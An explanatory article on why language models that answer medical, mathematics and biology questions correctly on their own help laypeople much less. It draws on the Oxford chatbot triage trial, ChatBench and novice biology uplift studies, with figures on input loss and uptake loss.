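# Why models that know the answer still fail when laypeople supply the inputs

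## What the gap is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer correctly when an expert has written the problem out in full. The *interaction gap* is how much less often people reach the right answer when they take the same problem to the same model in their own words. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where many people already ask chatbots whether a symptom needs a doctor, but the gap also appears in mathematics and physics questions.

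In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out, with a chatbot's help, what might be wrong and where to seek care. One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed into the space between the brain and the tissues that cover it. Two participants asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired, about this scenario, and their messages are reproduced in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from the light. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. The other reported the same stiff neck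 and trouble with light, but added that this was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room.

A doctor's note on such a patient might read like this invented example: "Woman of 46, new headache, no injury; began while climbing stairs and reached full intensity within a minute; neck stiff, cannot bring chin to chest; light hurts; vomited once; no loss of consciousness." The note includes the timing because doctors learn to ask for it. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, tells clinicians to find out how fast a severe headache came on and how long it took to peak, because a peak within one to five minutes is a warning sign of haemorrhage.

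Doctors also have a checklist for these patients, the Ottawa SAH Rule. According to *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*, the rule covers only alert adults with a new headache that peaked within an hour and was not caused by an injury. It calls for investigation if the patient has any one of six features: age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed loss of consciousness, onset during exertion, a headache that peaked instantly, or limited bending of the neck. The first participant's message contained two of the six but didn't mention how quickly the headache peaked, which is needed to tell whether the rule applies. That participant had read the same scenario as the other participant and could presumably have supplied the timing, but GPT-4o did not ask.

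Most people with a sudden severe headache do not have a haemorrhage. Across the studies of the rule that *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* reviews, an average of about 5% did. The right advice was therefore to get an urgent examination, whatever the cause turned out to be. Two chats also cannot prove that the word "suddenly" caused the different replies, because a chatbot can give different replies to identical messages. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the reason for such differences is unknown.

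### What a test question supplies

Developers commonly measure a model's medical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The most widely used medical benchmark is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues compiled from medical board examinations and described in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). Its English part has 12,723 questions, each with four answer options. One example in the paper describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination and includes chlamydia among the options. The question gives the three-day history, unprotected sex on a recent trip, his temperature and blood pressure, and the results of a urine test, a microscopic examination and a culture. The model only has to interpret these findings, because someone has already questioned, examined and tested the patient.

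Question writers aim for this completeness. NBME (2021), the American organisation that develops questions for the US medical licensing examination, tells writers to put every relevant fact before the answer options and to make the question answerable with the options covered. It says patients in the questions should ideally tell the truth. It accepts some surplus detail, because picking out the findings that matter is part of the skill being tested, but warns against following real patients too closely, since they bring atypical features and false leads. Even a little sorting makes questions harder, mainly for weaker candidates. In one set of questions on a childhood kidney disorder, 90% of the weakest fifth of candidates chose correctly when the question named the syndrome, but 66% did when they had to recognise it from a longer description, while the strongest fifth did almost as well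 with the description as with the name.

A layperson writing to a model does not know which facts matter. The message has no test results or list of options, and it may ask a narrower question than the one that needs answering. One participant in the Oxford study asked whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which makes a reply about stress more likely.

The Oxford scenarios fall between exam questions and real complaints. Each was a *vignette*, a short written case with an agreed correct answer, but included more detail than the answer required, so participants had to choose what to pass on. Three doctors revised the cases until they agreed on the best *disposition*, the recommended course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors each wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the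 researchers merged these into one answer key.

### Accuracy, gap and uplift

Three success rates on the same tasks are enough to describe what happens when people use a model.

*Model-alone accuracy* is how often the model is right when it receives the full written case or question directly. Bean and colleagues gave each model the scenario text and the questions that participants had to answer, and collected 60 responses per scenario. The answer format affects the score. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested two models on 396 multiple-choice questions. When the models could answer only with a letter, their scores differed by an average of 21 percentage points from those of people using the same models. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could reply in free text.

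*Person-alone accuracy* is how often people are right without the model, which depends on what else they may use. In *ChatBench*, they worked unaided. The Oxford control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a health website they trusted. A chatbot may well do better than an unaided person but no better than a web search.

*Assisted accuracy* is how often people's own final answers are correct after they use the model. A correct statement in the chat does not count unless the person's final answer reflects it.

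The interaction gap is model-alone accuracy minus assisted accuracy. *Uplift* is assisted accuracy minus person-alone accuracy.

| Invented study | Model alone | Person alone | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 30 points |
| B | 90% | 45% | 45% | 45 points | 0 points |
| C | 50% | 45% | 50% | 0 points | 5 points |

In study A, the chatbot doubles people's success, but they still reach only two thirds of the model's own performance. In study B, people would have done just as well without the chatbot. A developer who looked only at the first column could not tell these two studies apart. Study C has no gap, but only because its model is weak, and its users do worse than those in study A.

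Real studies have produced the first two patterns. On mathematics questions, Chang and colleagues found that people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, as in study A. The Oxford trial's result was like study B's or worse. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% and did not beat the control group. The gap can also be negative, when people catch a model's mistakes or steer it to a better answer. People using Llama-3.1-8b, a small and relatively weak model, were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of the questions that Chang and colleagues compared.

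### Input loss and uptake loss

A right answer can go missing at two points. Sometimes the model, working from what the user wrote, never produces it; the resulting part of the gap is *input loss*. At other times the answer appears in the conversation but not in the user's final decision, and that part is *uptake loss*. Every conversation either contains the right answer or does not, so assisted accuracy breaks down exactly:

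assisted accuracy = P(right answer appears in the conversation) × P(user adopts it, given that it appeared) + P(right answer does not appear) × P(user is right anyway)

The last term covers people who already knew the answer, guessed it, or sensibly ignored a bad reply.

Suppose 100 people consult a model with a model-alone accuracy of 90%. The right answer appears in 60 of the conversations, and 42 of those 60 users (70%) adopt it. Of the 40 who never see it, 8 (20%) are right anyway. Assisted accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, a gap of 40 points. Input loss is 30 points, the drop from 90 right answers on the full case to 60 in conversation. Uptake loss is 18 points, because 18 people saw the right answer but chose another. The two losses total 48 points, and subtracting 8 points for the people who were right without seeing the answer gives the 40-point gap.

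With the same numbers, assisted accuracy would rise to 65% if better questioning got the right answer into 90 conversations and people kept adopting it at the same rate. This would remove 30 points of input loss but gain only 15 points of accuracy, because 9 of the 30 people who newly see the right answer would still not adopt it, and 6 would have been right without it. If the messages stayed the same but everyone who saw the right answer adopted it, accuracy would be 68%. Both changes together would raise it to 92%, slightly above the model alone. The adoption rate might change in practice, since people who have answered a string of sensible questions may trust the reply more, or lose patience.

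Calculating the formula's terms requires conversation transcripts. The Oxford study used GPT-4o to list the medical conditions that the chatbots named, and *ChatBench* used it to judge whether the chatbots' answers were correct. Requiring only that the right answer "appears" in a conversation is a lenient standard. The Oxford chatbots named a little over two conditions per conversation on average, most of them wrong, so a participant could see the right one beside a wrong one and have no good way to choose. Some of what counts as uptake loss is therefore poor presentation by the model.

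Input loss isn't simply the user's fault, either. The first headache message was an *underspecified request*, meaning that it lacked information the right answer depended on. GPT-4o could have responded with a *clarifying question*, which a model asks to get missing information before or instead of answering. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, argued in The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and that users should not have to write the perfect query.

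A doctor taking a history decides after each reply whether to ask another question and, if so, which one. For a model, this kind of policy is called *active elicitation*. Questions take time and patience, so a good policy has to account for each one's *value of information*, which is how much knowing the answer before making a decision improves the expected outcome. Researchers often test such policies on a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person, because recruiting real people is slow and expensive. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for supplying the complete case, and describes a test in which one model plays a patient who knows only part of a case while another questions it and commits to a diagnosis after each round.

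### What it means for a model to know the answer

A model "knows" the answer here if it is correct when given the full case. The same model can answer the same case differently on different attempts, so this knowledge is a rate, such as 57 correct answers in 60 attempts. The rate also depends on the question. The Oxford models almost always named a relevant condition, but they chose the correct disposition (where to send the patient) in only 56.3% of cases.

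Success on the full case does not imply that a model has also reached the diagnosis when it replies to a vague message. GPT-4o replied about migraine because it received different text, and it had no unstated diagnosis of haemorrhage. Success on the full case also does not imply that a model can detect when a decisive fact is missing. Exam questions do not test that ability, because they are written to include every decisive fact.

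Whether a model asks for a missing fact depends partly on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then train it to hold a conversation. In much of this second stage, people or automated graders rate alternative replies to the same message, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply they rate highly. They judge a reply that only asks a question against replies that give an answer.

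## The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

The two headache conversations come from a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford, in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, described it as the largest user study of language models for helping the public with medical decisions. Bean and colleagues used ten scenarios and kept the conversations, so input loss and uptake loss can be estimated separately.

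### Participants, models and scenarios

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and collected their answers between 21 August and 14 October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, each with a mix of people similar to the national population: 340 people used GPT-4o, 343 used Llama 3, 314 used Command R+ and 301 formed the control group. Each participant could complete at most two scenarios, and recruitment continued until each group had supplied 600 responses.

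The trial included GPT-4o because the public was more likely to use it than any other model. It included Meta's Llama 3 because anyone can download and adapt it, so companies were likely to build medical products on it, and Cohere's Command R+ because it searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which model they had. They had to send it at least one message per scenario, with no upper limit. In the control group, people who searched the web often ended up on the website of the NHS, Britain's public health service. A few participants did not follow their instructions, so strictly speaking the trial measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot rather than the effect of using one.

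Five general practitioners and two intensive care doctors, with an average of 24 years' experience, worked on the scenarios and the answer keys. They chose common conditions whose symptoms a patient could describe without medical terms: subarachnoid haemorrhage, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stone pain, ulcerative colitis (an inflammatory bowel disease), anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and the common cold. Each scenario had separate sections on the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history.

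In the headache scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who is "suddenly experiencing a really severe headache", which began on a Friday night at the cinema. The word "suddenly", which one of the two participants left out, is in the scenario's first sentence. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* lists some other details: it hurts the student to look down, he drinks regularly, he shares a flat with six friends and he has just finished stressful exams. Only the pain on looking down points towards a haemorrhage. The other details could lead a participant or a model to suspect a hangover or stress.

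Bean and colleagues published their plan for the human experiment before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They added the tests of the models alone later. The researchers replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped some models from replying. Another 101 people dropped out after starting the scenarios, but each of the four groups lost between 20 and 30, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the results.

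### Scoring

Participants answered two questions about each scenario. For the first, they chose which healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

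The second question asked participants to name, in their own words, every medical condition they considered relevant to that decision. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. The scoring software accepted misspellings that differed from a listed name by up to 20% of the characters. When the researchers checked it against 200 answers they had scored by hand, it had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

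This is a generous standard. The doctors' list for the headache case included meningitis and cluster headache as well as subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a participant who wrote only "meningitis" would score. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts, but this figure does not measure how often they identified the haemorrhage or any other single diagnosis. The Star therefore overstated the result when it reported that the chatbots "correctly diagnosed the problem" 94% of the time. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a longer list had a better chance of a match. Participants' lists were short, averaging 1.33 conditions.

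### Chatbot users against the control group

Working alone, GPT-4o identified relevant conditions in 94.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 99.2% and Command R+ in 90.8%. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group reached 47.0%, according to a passage from the study quoted by VentureBeat, and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the same figure. Users of all three models did significantly worse than the control group on this measure, although Bean and colleagues describe them in their abstract as "no better than the control group".

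Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. VentureBeat reported this as "76% more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the control group, 47% named a relevant condition, so their odds were 47 to 53, or 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of 0.50 for the chatbot users, or a probability of about 33.5%. Since 47.0 divided by 33.5 is 1.4, the control group was about 40% more likely to name a relevant condition. Uplift was therefore negative, at roughly minus 13 percentage points.

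Dispositions did not differ clearly between the groups. In each chatbot group, fewer than 44.2% of choices were correct, and the rate across all 2,400 responses, including the control group's, was 43.0%. With 600 responses in each group, chance can produce a difference of about five percentage points, so the trial cannot exclude a small benefit or a small harm. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The researchers had considered whether cautious chatbots might instead send too many people to hospital, but found no significant evidence of this.

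The models were much weaker on this question even on their own. GPT-4o chose the right disposition in 64.7% of attempts, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. The interaction gap was therefore at least 20 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Command R+, while for Llama 3 it was too small to distinguish from chance. A person who passed on every detail and followed the reply exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place. Danielle Bitterman of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, suggested in The Star that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, which contain much less of the practical judgement doctors gain from experience.

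After the task, participants in the GPT-4o group were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at identifying relevant conditions and no better at choosing the right level of care.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the failure occurred. The models' replies included at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. These rates are lower than the models achieved alone but higher than users achieved in their final answers, so part of the drop occurred during the conversations and the rest between the conversations and the final answers.

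| Model | Relevant condition named by model alone | Named during conversation | Named in user's final answer | Points lost before it appeared | Points lost after it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 | over 31.2 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 | over 32.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 | over 38.7 |

With every model, more points were lost after a relevant condition had appeared than before. The average loss across the three models was about 26 points before and at least 34 after. The difference is clear for Command R+, where more than two thirds of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared. For the other two models, the losses before and after are nearly equal, and the rates in the third column have margins of error of about six points, enough to reverse which is larger. The split also depends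 on how accurately GPT-4o identified the named conditions.

The last column understates uptake loss, because some participants will have named a relevant condition that their chatbot never mentioned. Even if none did, at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer. Under 34.5% of participants in either group named one, while 65.7% of those using GPT-4o and 73.2% of those using Command R+ saw one.

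This limits what better questioning alone could have achieved. Suppose the models had asked for every missing fact, so that a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of conversations, and people had still adopted it about 49% of the time. Assisted accuracy would have risen from about 33.5% to about 46%, only enough to bring chatbot users level with the control group. This estimate assumes that nobody answered correctly unless the model had mentioned a relevant condition. If some people did, the adoption rate was lower and the improvement would have been smaller.

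Missing symptoms may not have caused all of the loss in the first half. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked them directly to name the relevant conditions. Participants chose their own questions, and someone who wanted to know only where to go for care might get sensible advice without a diagnosis. In other conversations, the model was given the facts but misinterpreted them.

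Later writers often cite the whole drop, from 94.9% to 34.5%, as if poor descriptions caused all of it. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, use it to support what they call the preformulation gap, the distance between a patient's vague or misleading complaint and a problem a clinician could work on. They acknowledge that the studies they cite do not all test the same task. But such a gap can explain only the losses that happen before the answer appears, which are fewer than half of the points here. Sumant Ranji, director of CODEX, a centre for research on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, likewise writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that accuracy fell when real users "provided the information", although he also mentions users who misinterpreted the reply.

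Accounts of the trial describe the failure differently. The University of Oxford called it a "two-way communication breakdown", in which participants did not know what the model needed and its replies mixed good and bad recommendations. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, a British Medical Association magazine article that includes interviews with two of the researchers, reported that a chatbot often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility.

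### What happened in the conversations

On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better. So participants narrowed down the models' suggestions but were not much good at telling which ones were correct.

The researchers also read 30 conversations in full, choosing one at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. In the other 9, the participant added nothing. In the remaining 14 conversations, the first message contained enough information to identify the condition.

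The researchers found that 16 of 30 conversations began with incomplete information. The Star summarised this as showing that about half the time, mistakes "appeared to be the result of user error". But the count included conversations that didn't end in a mistake, and leaving out information is a user error only if the model has no duty to ask for it. The sample is also small, so the result is compatible with a true rate between roughly 36% and 70%.

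In one of the incomplete messages, reproduced by VentureBeat, a participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour", sometimes with vomiting, that seemed to coincide with a takeaway meal. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Bean and colleagues note that the message lacked the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which might have pointed to gallstones. The message does call the pain severe, but it doesn't say how severe. The participant's guess that the takeaway was the cause may also have mattered, because it suggests a problem with something the person ate.

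Other failures came from the models. Twice, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two other replies each focused on a term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" (a complication of pregnancy) in one conversation and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, though all the participants were in Britain.

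The two headache conversations are harder to classify. Bean and colleagues present them as an extreme case of inconsistency, because two very similar messages received opposite advice. In *Medical chatbots* (2026), Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, describes them as a case of missing information. Lumley does not think this excuses the chatbot, since doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, learn what to ask non-specialists as part of their training. Both descriptions are accurate. The messages differed in a medically important fact, but even the one without it gave GPT-4o reason to ask a question before recommending painkillers.

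Some participants managed the exchange well. In the kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted one participant's symptoms, but the participant corrected it and reached a correct conclusion. Another participant seems to have withheld some symptoms on purpose, then checked the model's suggestions against them. That is a sensible way to test advice, but an analyst who read only the first message would have counted that message as incomplete.

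### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Trials with 1,298 people are expensive, and developers mostly rely on cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these tests would have predicted their trial's results.

The first was MedQA. The researchers picked 236 of its questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with the performance of the people who had used that model on the matching scenario. Models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. They outscored their users in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for conditions, and in 26 of the 30 for dispositions. In several cases a model scored more than 80% while its users scored below 20%.

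Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with trial results across scenarios, so they gave little indication of where people would struggle. Some of this may be noise, because some scenarios had few exam questions. Pneumonia and anaemia had 40 each, but subarachnoid haemorrhage had only 10 and tinnitus had 6, so one more right answer on tinnitus raises the score by 17 points. Such noise can hide a modest correlation, but it cannot account for differences of 60 points between exam and trial.

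For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and the two questions, and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted one of the three models until it was ready to answer. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

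The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. Their score on conditions fell between those of the models alone and the real participants, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the gap between the two. It reproduced none of the gap on dispositions, since the models alone had averaged 56.3%.

The simulated patients also varied much less than real people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did. Their scores did not predict well which scenarios real people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people did ten points better too. For dispositions the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33,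 or two to three points for every ten. For conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, indicating no relationship.

This result comes from one simulated patient with one set of instructions, so it may not hold for other simulations. A model trained on real patients' messages, for example, might omit the things that people omit. But the instructions came from earlier research that the researchers considered the state of the art for simulated medical conversations, and a developer relying on them would have expected nearly twice as many people to name a relevant condition as did.

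### The limits of the trial

The participants were not ill themselves and worked from written descriptions of symptoms, which they could consult while they typed. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they point out that the design leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, said in The Star that people may ask about their own health differently. It is uncertain whether real patients would do better or worse. Someone in pain might write a shorter and more confused message than a paid volunteer, but would also know things about the pain that no scenario contains and have a stronger reason to keep asking.

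All ten conditions were common, so participants may have recognised the symptoms. Bean and colleagues caution that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual presentations. The control group's advantage might shrink in those cases, because people would know less about the condition and find it harder to choose search terms.

The models date from 2024, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance, since newer or specialised models are likely to do better on medical tests. The Decoder notes that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, and that the researchers used developer interfaces, without the standing instructions that products such as ChatGPT add and that can change how a model converses. Separate evidence is needed to show whether later models or other test formats narrow the gap between how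 models perform alone and how they perform with users. Bean and colleagues left open whether better models would help real users more or would only score higher when tested alone, which would widen the gap.

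## The same comparison outside medicine

The Oxford scenarios may have been unusually hard to get a chatbot's help with, because participants had to choose which symptoms to mention and which suggested condition to believe. A mathematics question is short and complete, and has one correct answer. If the gap arose only because medical complaints are messy, it should disappear when people ask a model such a question.

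### Mathematics, physics and moral judgement

Chang and colleagues built *ChatBench* from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions. They chose 228 questions on elementary school to college mathematics, 84 on conceptual physics, and 84 on whether people in short stories behaved wrongly. In the main study, 650 people in the United States each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. A random half had to attempt each of the nine questions before consulting the chatbot, while the others could consult it immediately. Participants earned five dollars plus ten cents for each correct answer. The main study and two pilot studies together produced 7,336 conversations.

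Participants could not copy and paste the question, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on the screen, and to keep people from using other tools. A student who pastes in a homework problem would lose less accuracy and would probably score about as well as the model alone.

The table gives results for people who went straight to the chatbot. The model-alone figures come from 50 attempts at each question, with no constraints on the model's replies.

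| Subject and model | Model alone | Person alone | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics, GPT-4o | 99% | 78% | 92% | 7 points | 14 points |
| High-school mathematics, GPT-4o | 85% | 41% | 70% | 15 | 29 |
| College mathematics, GPT-4o | 73% | 28% | 52% | 21 | 24 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 97% | 55% | 84% | 13 | 29 |
| Moral questions, GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 79% | −7 | 6 |
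| Elementary mathematics, Llama | 88% | 81% | 86% | 2 | 5 |
| High-school mathematics, Llama | 64% | 45% | 62% | 2 | 17 |
| College mathematics, Llama | 41% | 40% | 46% | −5 | 6 |
| Physics, Llama | 62% | 46% | 67% | −5 | 21 |
| Moral questions, Llama | 49% | 79% | 72% | −23 | −7 |

With GPT-4o, there is a gap in physics and at all three levels of mathematics, and none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The widest is 21 points, in college mathematics, where people alone did little better than guessing. In the pilots, most people found these questions so hard that they tended to accept the chatbot's first answer. If participants in the main study did the same, much of the gap must have arisen before that answer appeared.

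With Llama, the only clear difference between the model alone and its users is on the moral questions, where users did far better. This doesn't show that the chatbot helped, since people scored 79% without it and 72% with it, a drop that chance could explain. Users rejected its wrong answers most of the time, but consulting it may still have lowered their scores slightly. The smaller differences in the table should be treated with caution, because the two sets of person-alone scores differ by 12 points in college mathematics. They come from different people answering the same questions, so they should agree.

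How a developer tests the model can determine whether users score above or below it. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when it could reply only with a letter and 85% when it could write out its working. Its users scored 70%, which is 21 points above the first score and 15 below the second. The average differences given earlier, 21 points for letter-only scores and 10 for free-text ones, ignore direction, so they don't show such reversals. The free-text score is the fairer standard because people who consult a chatbot get a written reply.

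On free-text scores without users, GPT-4o led the other model by 25 points. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 among people who had attempted the question first. Model-alone scores were also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with a model's help. The correlation between model-alone and assisted accuracy on each question was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Few people answered any one question, which weakens a correlation, but Chang and colleagues calculated that this alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher. Even a formula that combined model-alone and person-alone accuracy reached at most 0.63.

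### What users added and left out

Only 34% of the *ChatBench* conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so this figure depends on its accuracy.

Chang and colleagues found that users often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a mathematics problem needed. One question, for example, asks which of four numbers (458, 463, 547 or 559) does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. If a user asks only how to round to the nearest hundred, the model can explain the rule perfectly and the user can still choose wrongly, because the user never gave the model the four numbers.

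To measure this effect, they looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong that the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o had more than 300 such conversations. It gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so nearly two thirds of these failures were input loss. For Llama, which had 116 such conversations, input loss accounted for 77%.

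The balance was different in the Oxford trial, whose figures imply that at least 48% of the GPT-4o users who failed to name a relevant condition had seen one in their conversation. The answer format may explain part of the difference. Someone who reads "559" in a reply can match it to an option on the screen, but the Oxford users had no list of options to help them choose between "gallstones" and "indigestion".

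Users also repaired mistakes. Chang and colleagues picked out questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but a user answered correctly. The model had given the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, which suggests that something in the user's messages had helped it. In the rest, the user answered correctly without getting the right answer from the model, no doubt sometimes by guessing.

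Overall, the chatbots helped more often than they hurt. Among people who had attempted a question first, 54% of wrong answers became right after the conversation and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, anyone who is right more than about 84% of the time would get fewer answers right after asking a chatbot. The threshold will vary with the model and the subject, as the results on the moral questions suggest.

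The researchers also used the conversations to build a better simulated user. At first they only instructed GPT-4o to play a participant, and it succeeded far more often than real people did, as the simulated patients in the Oxford study had. They then trained it further on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 when the simulated user consulted GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it consulted Llama.

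That is a large improvement, but from a poor starting point. The free-text model-alone score, which needs no simulated user, already had a correlation of 0.49 with the accuracy of GPT-4o's users and 0.61 with that of Llama's. So for Llama, the trained simulation predicted real results only slightly better than the model-alone score did. The simulation also had an advantage because its test questions came from the same five subjects it had trained on.

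### Novices on biology tasks

*ChatBench* participants spent a few minutes on each question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the most demanding. One group could search the internet but not use language models. The other could also consult several leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The researchers chose tasks relevant to biosecurity to find out whether models put expert knowledge within reach of people who might misuse it.

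They report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group. That figure is an odds ratio, like the 1.76 in the Oxford trial. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with models, a little more than a threefold increase. This is still a large uplift. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts who had the internet but no models.

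On most task sets, however, the models did better still when they worked alone. On two sets they scored 49% and 61%, while assisted novices scored 25% and 42%. On another set the two did about equally well, with assisted novices scoring 41.3% and the models averaging 41.1%, while the control group scored 10.4%. Assisted novices clearly beat the best model alone on one set, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But the questions in that set were public, and a few participants found them posted in full online, so this result is weak evidence that people added something.

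The comparison probably favors the novices in other ways too. On the question sets, the models had to answer from a single prompt, while the novices had hours, a search engine and several models to check against each other. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to verify what they were told, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suggest that some relied on them too little. The sample was small. Ten people did all the question sets, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.

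Models gave no benefit on one of the eight sets, where the control group averaged 58% and assisted novices 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they think this removed the need to search for information, which a model might have helped with most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

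A trial in a real laboratory found much less uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, through eight weeks of practical work. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

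With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduced chance) to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

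Both studies tested novices with models from 2025, but the tasks were very different. In the computer-based study, participants received written tasks and had to submit an answer, a design or some code, all of which a model can produce. Participants in the laboratory study received only a goal. They had to work out how to reach it, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand. When something went wrong, the model received only what they typed or photographed. Even a correct instruction could fail if the person carried it out badly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to describe.

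The trial has no interaction gap, because a language model cannot do laboratory work alone. Comparing the two studies also does not isolate the effect of what users had to supply and do, since the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of success. Someone who fails one of three linked tasks fails the whole sequence, so a difference between groups is harder to detect than with separate questions.

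### When the pair beats both

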